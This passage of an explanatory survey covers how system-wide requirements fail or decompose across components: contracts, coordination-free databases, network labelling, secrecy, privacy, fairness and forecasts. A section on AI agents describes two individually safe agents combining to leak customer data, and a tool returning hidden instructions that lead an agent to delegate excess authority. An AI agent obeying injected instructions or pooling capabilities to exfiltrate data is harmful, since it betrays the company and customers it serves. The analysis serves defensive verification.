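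|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 3 | 329 s | Over 30 min | 24 s |
| Collaborative tasks | 4 | 50 s | 34 s | 4 s |
| Collaborative tasks, larger version | 6 | 156 s | 289 s | 13 s |
| Robots helping one another | 3 | 1.5 s | 1.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Robots helping one another | 5 | 15.7 s | 9.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Synchronised response | 3 | 439 s | Over 30 min | 10 s |

The contract made the check slower in three of the six cases, but in two others the check finished in time only with the contract. The contract helped most clearly after one agent changed, because the program didn't have to check the others again. These times don't include the time spent writing the contract.

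Agents that fail a check against this contract may still meet the global requirement. Loosening a requirement can also make a contract out of date. For example, if truck 1 stopped losing points for travelling in bad weather, a contract that sent truck 2 out in the rain would no longer give the best possible score.

### Working out what the last component must do

If all but one of the components already have contracts, a program can calculate what the remaining component must guarantee. This operation is the quotient of the global contract by the existing ones. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, compute this quotient for GR(1), a restricted logic that can state what holds at the start, what holds at every step and what must keep recurring.

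One example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A supervisor sends speed commands, and the car follows each one to within 0.5 metres per second by the next step, one second later. The global requirement limits the car's next speed, in metres per second, to the distance to the obstacle in metres minus 1. The supervisor must leave room for the car's error, so it may command at most the distance minus 1.5. At 4 metres from an obstacle, the highest permitted command is 2.5 metres per second. The program derives this rule from the global contract and the car's contract. It also derives an obligation to keep commanding at least 2 metres per second at some moments when the road is clear, so that the supervisor can't meet its contract by never moving the car.

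The program can also combine existing contracts, which revealed an incompatibility in the example. Between 15 and 20 metres from an obstacle, the supervisor could treat the road as clear and command a speed below 2 metres per second, but the car's contract assumes commands of at least 2 metres per second whenever the car is moving. The combined contract therefore assumes that the road never counts as clear within 20 metres of an obstacle, which neither original contract states. Computing the combined contract and the supervisor's obligation took a median of 0.93 seconds over ten runs.

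The main difficulty is removing variables that shouldn't appear in the result, such as signals between components inside the system. Removing them exactly can produce a condition that GR(1) can't express. Narter and colleagues therefore compute an approximation, so an obligation may be stricter than necessary but never too weak. In random tests, none of the 16,000 results was unsound. Approximations that tighten a condition were exact in 35.3 per cent of the non-trivial cases, and those that loosen one were exact in 78.6 per cent.

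The computing time depends mostly on how many variables the program has to remove. On one family of yes-or-no problems, it rose from 0.06 seconds for two variables to 27 seconds for six and more than 600 for eight. Requirements that something must keep happening added little time. With up to eight of them, the approximate method took at most 0.36 seconds, while an exact method took 62 seconds with five and more than 300 with six. But with seven variables to remove, the exact method took 7.8 seconds and the approximate method took 137.

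The approximation can be too strict, so a suitable component may still exist even when the computed obligation is impossible to satisfy. In one small example, nothing can satisfy the approximate condition, although the exact condition is satisfiable. Similarly, one contract may refine another even if the refinement check fails.

Computing the quotient still requires contracts for all the other components. Ioannis Filippidis and Richard Murray's method starts from the system-level requirement instead. According to Narter and colleagues, it decomposes a GR(1) requirement into contracts that the components can implement, and hides from each component variables it doesn't need.

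### Sharing out a requirement on positions and times

Signal temporal logic describes quantities that vary continuously, such as positions, over specified periods. A formula might require two robots to stay within 4 metres of each other from minute 5 to minute 10. Maria Charitidou and Dimos Dimarogonas published a method in 2021 that divides such requirements among teams of agents. The form of each team's obligation is fixed in advance: the team must stay inside a box. An optimiser then searches for the largest boxes that ensure the global requirement is met when every team stays inside its own.

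Suppose the two robots move along a line. If robot 1 stays between l₁ and u₁ and robot 2 between l₂ and u₂, they are always close enough exactly when

u₁ − l₂ ≤ 4 and u₂ − l₁ ≤ 4.

Adding the two inequalities shows that the lengths of the two ranges can total at most 8 metres. The robots could each have 4 metres, or one could have 2 and the other 6. Maximising the product of the lengths gives 4 and 4, because 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 2 × 6 = 12. As with quotas, an unequal division may be better if one robot has more ground to cover. With either division, the robots can no longer travel a long way together, because their ranges stay in place.

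If two robots must meet at some time between minute 5 and minute 10, requiring each to enter its range during that period is not enough, because robot 1 can leave before robot 2 arrives. The obligations must also fix a common moment, such as minute 8, or make one robot stay in its range for the whole period. Either choice rules out some meetings that the original requirement permitted.

Other researchers let the local obligations depend on one another. Narter and colleagues mention one such method, by Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2022), which computes compatible local contracts for controllers that affect one another. If an optimiser finds no solution with a given template, boxes of another shape or a different meeting time might still work. If it finds one, someone still has to check that each robot can move fast enough to stay within its range.

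## Which system-wide properties cannot be kept or checked without communication?

Two offices keep copies of the same payroll. While the connection between them is down, each office adds an employee, checks that employee number 5 is free in its own copy and assigns it. Each entry is valid in its own copy, but when the offices combine their records, two people have the same number. If each office had raised somebody's salary instead, the combined records would still have been valid.

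Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, turned this difference into a test called invariant confluence. An invariant is a condition that every state of the database must satisfy. In the test, two replicas start from the same valid state and carry out transactions without contact, each staying valid at every step. The transactions pass if merging the two resulting states always gives a valid state, whatever the replicas did. In symbols, if D₁ and D₂ are two such states with a common ancestor, then D₁ ⊔ D₂ must be valid, where ⊔ stands for merging. Like the mixing test for product sets, this test checks whether choices that are acceptable separately are still acceptable together.

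Bailis and his co-authors prove that a system can keep every state valid, let replicas handle requests using only their own data, and have their copies eventually agree if and only if its transactions pass the test. If the transactions pass, each replica can check requests against its own copy, and merging copies never violates the invariant. If they fail, some pair of valid states merges into an invalid one. Two disconnected replicas can each receive requests that lead to a different one of those states. As in the broken-connection argument about shared units, both accept their requests, and the merged state violates the invariant.

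### Counters, withdrawals and names

Suppose a counter starts at 10 and may not fall below 10. One replica adds 3 and the other adds 4, so the merged counter is 17. Additions only move the counter further from the limit, so they pass the test. But the merge must keep both additions. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, 2018) describes counters that do this by counting every increase and decrease. If the replicas kept only the latest value, the result would be 13 or 14.

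The same additions break the rule if the counter may not exceed 15. The replicas reach 13 and 14, which are both valid, but the merged counter is 17. Whether agents need to communicate therefore depends on both the limit and the permitted changes.

Withdrawals from a shared balance can overdraw it for the same reason. If the balance is 100 euros and two branches each pay out 60, each branch records 40 left, but the merged balance is −20. Escrow avoids this by dividing the balance between the branches beforehand.

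Unique names can also be divided beforehand. If one payroll office assigns only odd employee numbers and the other only even ones, their choices never clash, and both can add employees without coordinating. This works because each request is now for any unused number rather than a specific one. An employee who wants number 5 still has to apply to the office that assigns odd numbers, and a third office can't start assigning numbers until it has its own share.

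Dividing the numbers doesn't help if they must also run without gaps. If the first office assigns 1 and 3 before the second has assigned anything, number 2 is missing.

### How many ordinary rules pass?

Bailis and colleagues classified 17 combinations of invariants and changes, of which 11 passed. These are some of them, restated for the payroll where possible:

| Invariant | Change | Safe without coordination? |
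|---|---|---|
| Employee numbers are unique | Assign a particular number | No |
| Employee numbers are unique | Assign any number from the replica's own share | Yes |
| Numbers run in sequence | Add a record | No |
| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee | Yes |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department | No |
| Every employee's department exists | Delete a department and everyone in it | Yes |
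| A counter stays above a minimum | Add | Yes |
| A counter stays above a minimum | Subtract | No |
| A stored total matches the records | Update a record and the total | Yes |
| A list has a fixed length | Replace an item | No |

Deleting a department fails the test because another office may be adding an employee to it at the same time. Deleting the records of everyone in the department as well restores the invariant, but this also removes the new employee's record. The firm may not want that, and the test can't detect the problem unless a rule forbids it.

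Bailis and colleagues examined TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesaler's orders. Ten of its twelve invariants can be kept without communication. The other two require order numbers to run in sequence within each sales district. They gave each order a temporary unique number, then assigned the final number from a counter on a single server just before the order completed. Waiting for that counter took less than 0.2 per cent of the processing time.

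With eight servers, this design handled 640,000 orders per second. A version that locked records across servers levelled off at 40,000. The locking version reached 87,000 when the test spread the orders over more warehouses, because fewer orders then competed for the same records. On 200 servers, the new design handled 12.7 million orders per second, about 25 times the best earlier result the researchers knew of. They didn't run the locking version at that scale, so the 25-fold gain is over a different system, and part of it may come from the hardware.

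Distance makes coordination slower still. Bailis and colleagues calculated that if servers in Virginia and Oregon had to agree on every change to a record, they could change it only about 12 times per second. *Keeping CALM* (Alvaro, 2019) cites work in which fast storage systems, even within a single machine, could spend 90 per cent of their time waiting for coordination.

### When new information can't overturn an answer

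Agents may also need to communicate before they announce a result. Suppose several servers look for programs stuck in a circle, each waiting for the next. A server that finds such a circle can report it immediately, because information about other programs won't change that finding. But if the servers are looking for files that nobody uses, each must hear from all the others before reporting one, because any of them might have a record of someone using it.

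The search for circles is monotone, meaning that more input never forces a program to withdraw an earlier output. Joseph Hellerstein conjectured in 2010 that a task can produce consistent results without coordination exactly when it is monotone. Tom Ameloot and colleagues later proved this conjecture, known as CALM ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), for database queries in a particular network model.

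Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, notes that people have applied the theorem well beyond what that proof covers. He extends it to any task we can describe by listing the permitted outputs for each input. If every input has one permitted output, the original criterion still applies. In his example, three voters choose between two candidates. After one vote for each, an official can announce "no majority yet" without waiting, because the third vote adds to that answer instead of contradicting it. If every announcement must be final, the official must close the polls before announcing "no majority", because a third vote would give one candidate a majority.

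When a task permits several outputs, as many do, the new criterion requires that whichever permitted outputs the agents announce separately, they can extend them to a common permitted output by combining what they know. Two servers that list different parts of the same road network meet this criterion because they can merge their lists, but two servers that choose different leaders do not.

Invariant confluence is a special case. If two offices give number 5 to different people, the database may contain either entry but not both, so no permitted state extends both offices' records. Somebody must make a decision that rules out one entry. If only one office may assign that number, the offices don't need to exchange messages, because no other office can make a conflicting decision.

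The criterion also shows why examining each part of a system separately can be misleading. Suppose a counter only rises, and a second program must give a final answer on whether the counter has reached 10. The program can't safely answer "no" at 7, because the counter may rise later. But if the counter can never go above 9, "no" is always right, and neither part needs coordination.

Two rules that each work without coordination can require it when combined. Suppose one rule permits a committee of Ann alone, Bob alone, or Ann, Bob and Cy. If one office appoints Ann and another appoints Bob, they can satisfy the rule by adding Cy later. A second rule permits Ann alone, Bob alone, or Ann, Bob and Dee, so they could satisfy that rule by adding Dee. Together, the rules permit only Ann alone or Bob alone, so the offices have to agree beforehand which of them to appoint.

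These results only show when a decision is unavoidable. The number of messages it takes depends on who may make the decision and what they already know.

### Why agents can't see whether their network is connected

Some properties are hard to check even when nothing changes. Suppose 12 agents, numbered 1 to 12, have two links each, and each agent can see up to two links away in each direction. The agents may form a single ring, or agents 1 to 6 may form one ring and agents 7 to 12 another. We want a rule that makes at least one agent raise an alarm if the network is disconnected, and none if it is connected.

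No such rule exists. In the two smaller rings, agent 6 sees agents 4, 5, 6, 1 and 2 in a row. It would see the same row in a single ring ordered 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. That ring is connected, so agent 6 mustn't raise an alarm when it sees that row. The same argument applies to every other agent, so no agent raises an alarm when there are two separate rings. If the agents could see further, we could repeat the argument with larger rings. Pairwise checks on two-colouring failed for a similar reason, because they gave the same result for a triangle as for a ring of four.

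Knowing that there are twelve agents doesn't help as long as nobody can see more than five. If the agents in a ring of six could pass messages all the way round it, they would count only six and know that some were missing. But if they didn't know the total, even unlimited messages wouldn't be enough, because they would receive the same messages whether or not another ring existed.

### How labels make the check local

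The agents can detect the break if each has a label giving its distance from agent 1. Agent 1's label is 0, and every other agent checks that at least one neighbour's label is one less than its own. In a single ring, every check passes if the labels are correct. In two separate rings, the check always fails somewhere in the ring without agent 1. Whatever the labels are, an agent with the smallest label in that ring has no neighbour with a smaller one, so it raises an alarm.

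This requires every agent to know in advance that agent 1 is the reference point. If each label specified its own reference point, the second ring could use agent 7, and its labels would look correct.

Amos Korman, Shay Kutten and David Peleg developed a general theory of such labels in 2005, under the name "proof labelling schemes". One of their problems concerns a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the agents without forming a cycle. In a connected network, each agent except one, the root, points to a neighbour as its parent. Labels contain the root's name and the agent's distance from the root along the tree. Each agent checks three things:

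- All its neighbours' labels name the same root as its own.
- If its distance is 0, it is the root that its label names, and it has no parent.
- If its distance is greater than 0, its parent's distance is one less.

If no agent raises an alarm, the parent links form a spanning tree. The network is connected, so all the labels name the same root, and only that agent can have distance 0. Following parents from any other agent reduces the distance by one at each step, so the path can't loop and must end at the root.

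With n agents numbered from 1 to n, a name and a distance each take about log₂ n bits, so each label takes about 20 bits for a thousand agents and 40 for a million. Korman, Kutten and Peleg also proved that labels for this task can't grow more slowly than log n.

A planner who sees the whole network must first produce the labels, or the agents can do it themselves by passing messages outwards from the root. The agents don't have to trust whoever produced the labels, because no labels can make a false tree pass every check. But wrong or outdated labels can cause false alarms. If the link between agents 1 and 2 in the ring of twelve breaks, the network stays connected, but agent 2's label still shows a distance of 1. Agent 2 raises an alarm until agents 2 to 6 have new labels.

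Other properties need much longer labels. For any property that a computer can decide, each label can contain a map of the whole network. Neighbours compare their maps with one another and check them against their own links. For a thousand agents, the map takes about 500,000 bits. Mika Göös and Jukka Suomela showed in 2011 that labels for some properties, such as having a symmetry, must be almost as long as a full map.

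### Treaties that limit when agents talk

Even when a property needs communication, the agents may not need to communicate at every step. In *The Homeostasis Protocol*, Roy, Kot and colleagues (2015) let servers work separately as long as their changes can't affect what a transaction does elsewhere. A program analyzes the transactions' code to find the possible paths through it and the condition under which each path applies. The servers then agree on a treaty, a condition that keeps them on the current path, and split it into local treaties that each server can check alone.

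In one example, a transaction adds 1 to x if x + y is below 10 and otherwise subtracts 1. Suppose one server stores x = 2 and another stores y = 3. The servers could agree on a treaty that keeps x at most 4 and y at most 5. The total then stays below 10, so the first server can run the transaction twice without fetching y. A third run would raise x to 5, so the servers exchange values and make a new treaty.

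These local treaties are quotas, but the total of 10 is the point at which the code's behavior changes, not a cap that the system must respect. The servers may cross it after they have communicated.

Roy and colleagues also consider three sites that record sales while a fourth keeps a list of the two largest. The three sites need to report only sales above the smaller value on the list, rather than every sale. If the list contains 100 and 91, a site can skip reporting a sale of 88 but must report one of 95, after which the fourth site sends the new threshold of 95 to the other three.

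If 1,000 different values arrive in random order, the mth value has a probability of 2/m of being among the two largest so far, for m of at least 2. Adding these probabilities, and 1 for the first value, gives about 14 expected reports. Each report leads to three messages with a new threshold, so the expected total is about 56 messages instead of 1,000. But if each value is larger than the last, all 1,000 are reported and the method needs 4,000 messages.

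Treaties are therefore most useful when changes are small and rarely affect a decision. Roy and colleagues designed their protocol for such cases, though it gives correct results in others too. It needs all the transaction code in advance. Their basic programming language has no loops, but it can express all five TPC-C transactions. *Scaling Out Acid Applications with Operation Partitioning* (2018) objects that treaties in general require either a person who understands the application or a special language of this kind.

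### Watching a function of an average

A limit on a total is easy to split into local treaties, but many other limits are harder to split. Suppose the average position of four drones must stay at least 3 kilometres from an airport. Keeping each drone that far away isn't enough, because drones on opposite sides of the airport can have an average position directly above it.

In 2006, Izchak Sharfman, Assaf Schuster and Daniel Keren published a method for such problems known as geometric monitoring. All the drones first report their positions and learn the centre, e. As drone i moves, it adds its own movement since that report, dᵢ, to the old centre to get the point uᵢ = e + dᵢ. It then draws a circle whose diameter is the line from e to uᵢ. As long as no drone's circle comes within 3 kilometres of the airport, neither does the true centre.

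The proof is short. The true centre, v, is the average of the points uᵢ. A point v lies inside or on the circle for drone i exactly when

(e − v) · (uᵢ − v) ≤ 0,

where the dot is the scalar product. The differences uᵢ − v average to zero, so these products do too. They can't all be positive, so v is in at least one of the circles. If all the circles are clear of the forbidden zone, so is v.

Suppose the last reported centre was 5 kilometres east of the airport. The drones then move as follows:

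| Drone | Movement since the report | Closest its circle comes to the airport |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 km west, towards the airport | 3.00 km |
| 2 | 4 km north | 3.39 km |
| 3 | 4 km south | 3.39 km |
| 4 | 6 km east | 5.00 km |

The true centre is now 6 kilometres from the airport, and no drone has to send a message. The drones don't have to report again as long as they stay within 2 kilometres of their reported positions, whatever direction they fly in. If they all reported once a minute instead, they would send 240 messages an hour. In tests on real data streams, Sharfman and his colleagues also found that this method needed considerably less communication than collecting the data at a central site.

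If drone 1 flies another kilometre west, its circle comes within 2 kilometres of the airport and it has to report, although the true centre is still 5.75 kilometres away. Resolving this doesn't always require every drone to report. Drones 1 and 4 can average their movements of 3 kilometres west and 6 kilometres east, and both continue as if they had moved 1.5 kilometres east. This leaves the average for the whole group unchanged, and both circles are clear again.

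Drone 1 must wait for this reply before flying further if the centre must never enter the zone, but it can keep flying if the monitor only raises an alarm. Unnecessary reports also become a bigger problem in large groups. In a group of 100, a drone that moves 3 kilometres shifts the centre by only 30 metres, but its circle is as large as in a group of four.

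## Why can agents that are each safe be unsafe together?

Checks on individual agents can miss dangers that the agents create together, just as drones that each keep their distance from an airport can still have an average position directly above it. Suppose a company runs two AI agents. One can read customer files but can't contact anyone outside the company, and the other can send email but can't open the files. Neither can leak customer data on its own, so each would pass an individual check. But if the agents can exchange messages, the first can send a file's contents to the second, which can email them to anyone.

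### Abilities that are dangerous only in combination

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) reduces this problem to a forbidden capability f, two other capabilities u₁ and u₂, and the rule that having both u₁ and u₂ gives access to f. In the company, u₁ is reading files, u₂ is sending email and f is leaking data. A set of capabilities is safe if no chain of rules leads from it to f, so {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe but {u₁, u₂} isn't.

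The failure can occur only if some rule has more than one precondition. If every rule had only one, we could trace any capability the agents obtained together, rule by rule, to a single capability that one of them had at the start. That agent could have obtained the later capability alone.

Spera concludes that developers who check components separately and then combine them have no formal guarantee of safety, however good the components are. The example shows that separate checks aren't enough, but it doesn't show that assume-guarantee contracts would fail. The file reader's contract can assume that no agent it communicates with can send email outside the company. The other agent can't guarantee this, so a check of the two contracts rejects the pair before it runs. Spera distinguishes the example from the failures that contracts address because neither agent violates its guarantee, but that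 is true only if the contracts don't mention the other agent's capabilities.

Spera's criterion for groups gives a sound way to split the system-wide safety constraint into obligations for individual agents. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. A group is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include such a set. A designer can therefore keep every group safe by picking one capability from each minimal unsafe set and denying it to every agent. However, no agent can then use those capabilities, even where they would be harmless.

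Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would rule out a fast method unless P = NP. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper includes a fast algorithm for finding everything a set of capabilities leads to. Running it once on the whole set, and once with each capability left out, is enough to decide whether the set is a minimal unsafe set. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still take very long because there may be so many. If a forbidden result takes ten steps and either of two tools can do each step, there are at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets.

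Spera found that 42.6 per cent of 900 multi-tool tasks from two public datasets included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such requirements are common, but it does not measure how often they lead to anything dangerous. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method. The paper lists tests on two more datasets as pending.

### When the danger depends on the partner

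*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) constructs agents that are dangerous only with certain partners. Sender i sends the number i and stops. Receiver j runs a dangerous program if the number j arrives, and otherwise stops. Every agent is safe in isolation, where no messages arrive. A sender and a receiver are unsafe together exactly when their numbers match.

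They prove that no list of approved agents can allow exactly the safe pairs. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four have to be on the list. The list then also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe. The safe pairs therefore fail the mixing test for product sets, which, as before, rules out only an exact split. A stricter list is sound if it includes only agents that never run the dangerous program, whatever messages they receive. Such a list excludes every receiver, even though most pairs are harmless.

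This stricter list works only if a single agent performs the dangerous act. In another construction, agent 1 turns a number x into, say, 2x + 1, and agent 2 recovers x and runs the forbidden program on it. Neither agent's program computes the same function as the forbidden one, so a guard that blocks only exact equivalents allows both. The result depends partly on this narrow definition of danger. Agent 2's program does everything the forbidden one does but takes its input in a different format, so a reasonable guard would block it.

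A program can always check such a group by simulating it as a whole if memory and running time are finite. But if each agent can be in 1,000 situations, ten agents together can be in up to 10³⁰. Franco and Gershenson prove that checking a group is PSPACE-hard even when each agent is small enough to check in constant time, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist.

In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) looked for dangerous combinations in the protocols that AI agents use, and found 20 violations in five models of protocols joined together. In their main example, a tool returns text containing hidden instructions through MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools. A program that links MCP to A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, passes on the effects, and an agent then delegates more authority than it received. This example doesn't show two safe parts becoming unsafe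 together because, by their own account, MCP's reference software didn't clean the text that tools return, and A2A sets no limits on delegation.

### Requirements that compare runs

A system meets a safety or liveness property if each of its runs does. For some requirements, we can't judge a run without knowing what other runs are possible. Suppose a service must respond within one second on average over all its runs, and half of them take 1.3 seconds. The service meets this requirement if the other half take 0.5 seconds, but not if they take 0.9.

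*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty H as a set of sets of traces. If T is the set of all traces a system can produce, the system satisfies an ordinary property P when T ⊆ P and satisfies H when T ∈ H.

Many secrecy requirements are like this. Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, requires that secret inputs make no difference to what the public can observe. For every trace, the system must have another with the same public events and no secret inputs. If a screen shows a 1, nobody can tell from that run alone whether it would have shown a 1 with a different secret.

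With such requirements, replacing a component with a more restricted one is no longer always safe. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the possible outputs reveal nothing about it. A replacement that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs the original could produce, but it leaks the secret. They show that safety hyperproperties, which a finite set of finite observations can refute, still hold after such replacements.

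Secrecy can also fail when someone combines two publications that are each harmless alone. Let s be a secret bit and k a random bit chosen by a fair coin toss. The masked secret, s XOR k, is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Secret s | Random key k | Masked secret s XOR k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If only agent 1 publishes k, readers learn nothing about s, because the coin toss didn't depend on s. If only agent 2 publishes the masked secret, they also learn nothing about s, because the masked secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is. But anyone who sees both bits can work out s, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

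If each agent can either publish or stay silent, this is the case of two agents and one forbidden pair. Agent 1 can promise to keep k to itself, and agent 2 may then publish. Splitting a global constraint therefore still makes sense for hyperproperties, as long as a behaviour means all the possible runs of an agent's program, not just one.

### How feedback can reveal a secret

Noninterference needs a different definition for systems that make random choices. One such definition, generalised noninterference, requires that for any two runs of a system, there is a third possible run that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. Daryl McCullough showed in the 1980s that two systems can each satisfy this definition and still leak secrets when connected.

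Suppose two offices, A and B, handle secret messages. Each can also send any number of dummy messages. At the end of the day, each announces whether the total number of messages it sent and received was odd or even. If A announces "odd", outsiders learn nothing about how many messages it received, because it could have sent an odd or an even number. The same is true of B.

Now suppose the offices send all their messages to each other, and A also receives secret messages from outside. Every message between the offices counts once at A and once at B, so A's total exceeds B's by the number of secret messages. If A receives three secret messages, A sends B four messages and B sends A two, then A handles nine and B handles six. They announce "odd" and "even", so the public learns that A received an odd number of secret messages.

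The leak depends on feedback. If B sent its dummy messages elsewhere, A wouldn't count them, and B's announcement would no longer help outsiders. McCullough conjectured that systems with noninterference keep it when they are connected without feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee proved this in *The composability of non-interference* (1995) and also gave a way to connect systems with feedback without losing the property.

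Another solution is to require each system to have a stronger secrecy property. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which a combined system has whenever all its parts have it.

John McLean's *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties* explains more generally when composition preserves secrecy. It describes secrecy requirements as closure conditions: mixing two of a system's runs in a specified way must produce another of its runs. These conditions are neither safety nor liveness properties, so Abadi and Lamport's rule for combining promises doesn't apply. McLean found that the conditions generally still hold when systems run side by side or in a chain, but often fail when there is feedback between them.

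If each agent satisfies separability, a stricter requirement, the combined system does too, even with feedback. Separability requires secret activity to be independent of public activity, so that the secret half of any run can occur with the public half of any other. Neither office satisfies it, because the announcements depend on the number of secret messages. But it forbids harmless arrangements too, such as a secret log of public requests.

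Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) distinguish between a security policy, which states what public users mustn't learn, and a security property, which puts the policy into practice. Several properties can satisfy the same policy. A designer who expects feedback can therefore choose a property that still holds with feedback and decide whether the extra restrictions are worthwhile.

All these definitions of secrecy for systems with random choices depend only on which runs are possible, not on how likely they are. A system that publishes a secret bit correctly 99 per cent of the time and flips it the rest of the time can satisfy them, because both outputs are possible for either secret.

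### Dividing a privacy budget

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, compares probabilities instead. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. A program M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O).

If ε is 0, the record makes no difference to the output. A larger ε allows the output to reveal more.

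Suppose two agents with privacy parameters ε₁ and ε₂ each publish an output and make their random choices independently. The probability of both outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one record can multiply the separate probabilities by at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so it can multiply their product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂). The combined privacy loss is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂, so a designer can divide a total privacy budget into quotas for the agents.

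The sum rule fails for the key and the masked secret because the agents' random choices aren't independent, since both depend on the same coin toss. Each publication has ε = 0 on its own, but together they reveal the whole secret.

Sharing the budget also reduces accuracy. A standard way to publish a count is to add random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 1.4 when ε = 1. If ten agents share that budget equally, each has ε = 0.1 and must add noise with a standard deviation of about 14. Even if they all publish the same count and readers average the ten answers, the average has a standard deviation of about 4.5, roughly three times that of a single agent using the whole budget.

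Adding up the losses is often too cautious. In 2010, Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a bound whose main term grows with the square root of the number of publications. For 100 publications with ε = 0.1 each, addition gives 10. Their bound gives about 6.3 if we add one in a million to the right-hand side of the definition.

Differential privacy also gives a weaker guarantee than noninterference. With ε = 1, someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a person was in the database could become up to 73 per cent sure of it.

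### Fair decisions with unfair results

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) examines individual fairness, which requires a decision process to give similar chances to people who are similar for the purpose of the decision. If u and v have chances p_u and p_v, the requirement is |p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v), where D measures how different u and v are for that purpose.

Suppose a household goods company and an employer compete for a website's only advertising slot, and the goods company wins whenever both bid. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each of them 80 per cent of the time. Ana is more interested in household goods than Ben is, so the goods company bids for her 50 per cent of the time and for him 10 per cent. Each advertiser is fair by its own measure, but Ana sees the job advertisement with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent, and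 Ben with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that no tie-breaking rule solves the problem in general. For any such rule, and any two tasks that treat at least some people differently, some fair decision processes become unfair when they compete.

They propose choosing a task at random before looking at the person, then letting only that task's advertiser decide. If each task is equally likely to be chosen, Ana and Ben each see the job advertisement 40 per cent of the time. The advertisers don't have to change how they decide, but more slots stay empty. Ana sees no advertisement 35 per cent of the time instead of 10, and Ben 55 per cent instead of 18.

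Small differences can also accumulate. Suppose ten colleges decide independently, and each must keep two similar applicants' chances of admission within 10 percentage points of each other. If every college gives Ana a 10 per cent chance and Ben none, each college is within the limit. But Ana has a 65 per cent chance of getting into at least one college, while Ben has none.

Components that are each unfair can also form a fair system. If one college admits only Ana and an equally good one admits only Ben, each college treats them unequally, but both get a place. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that you can't tell whether a system is fair by testing its components separately.

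### Forecasts that don't add up

Probabilities have to be consistent with one another. Suppose one agent gives a Republican a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, and another gives a Democrat 60 per cent. Each number is reasonable alone, but if one of the two must win, they should add up to 100 per cent. Anyone who bets on both candidates, paying 60 cents for each bet that returns a dollar if it wins, will spend $1.20 and get back $1.

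*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows how this happens when language models divide up the work. In one case, four models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest US stock market launch by an AI start-up in 2026. No model knew that the four sectors covered all the possibilities, and the models' estimates added up to 250 per cent.

Kotawala proves that checking each component's forecasts separately guarantees consistent combined forecasts only if the consistent combinations form a product set, meaning that what one component may forecast doesn't depend on what the others forecast. Probabilities that must add up to 1 don't meet this condition. Splitting that requirement so that the models need not communicate leaves each model only one number it may give, just as the rule that an even number of agents must pick an action leaves each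 agent only one choice.

To measure the problem, Kotawala assigned related questions at random to four mid-range models, after making each model's own forecasts consistent. Across 1,876 combinations, the inconsistent share ranged from 33 per cent for questions linked by "and" to 94 per cent for sets of outcomes of which exactly one had to happen. With a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the share for such sets was 97.8 per cent. But any deviation counted as inconsistent, and probabilities from different models rarely add up to exactly 1. The average size of the inconsistency fell by 39 per cent with the stronger panel.

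The practical harm depends on who uses the forecasts. Correcting them raised the typical payoff of simulated bets by about 12 per cent for bettors who used the forecasts as they were, but by less than 1 per cent for those who first made them consistent.

Giving the models more information reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it. For 20 sets of outcomes, Kotawala showed each model the other outcomes, the requirement that the total be 1 and the other models' first estimates. The average inconsistency, measured as the distance to the nearest consistent forecast, fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but it rose in three sets. Since the models received the rule and the estimates together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

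Communication can remove the inconsistency. In another test, a planning model that could query the specialists repeatedly before submitting its forecasts produced no inconsistent results in 200 trials. It made about 6.7 calls per outcome. A simple calculation can also remove the inconsistency with only one call per outcome, usually by subtracting the same amount from every estimate so that they add up to 1. But the program needs access to all the estimates and information about how the questions are related.

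Real components may also be inconsistent on their own, a case that Kotawala's main experiment excluded. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether frontier models' probability estimates follow the law of total probability, under which the chance of an event equals the sum of the chances of the separate ways it can occur. Some models were significantly more consistent than others. In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so an inconsistency can be a sign that an answer is wrong.

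### When many banks follow the same limit

A rule that protects one bank can harm a group of banks. A bank's equity is the value of its assets minus its debts, and its leverage is its assets divided by its equity. Suppose a rule caps leverage at 10, and a bank has assets of 100 and equity of 10. If the price of its assets falls by 1 per cent, it has assets of 99 and equity of 9, so its leverage rises to 11. To return to 10, it must sell assets worth 9 and use the money to repay debt.

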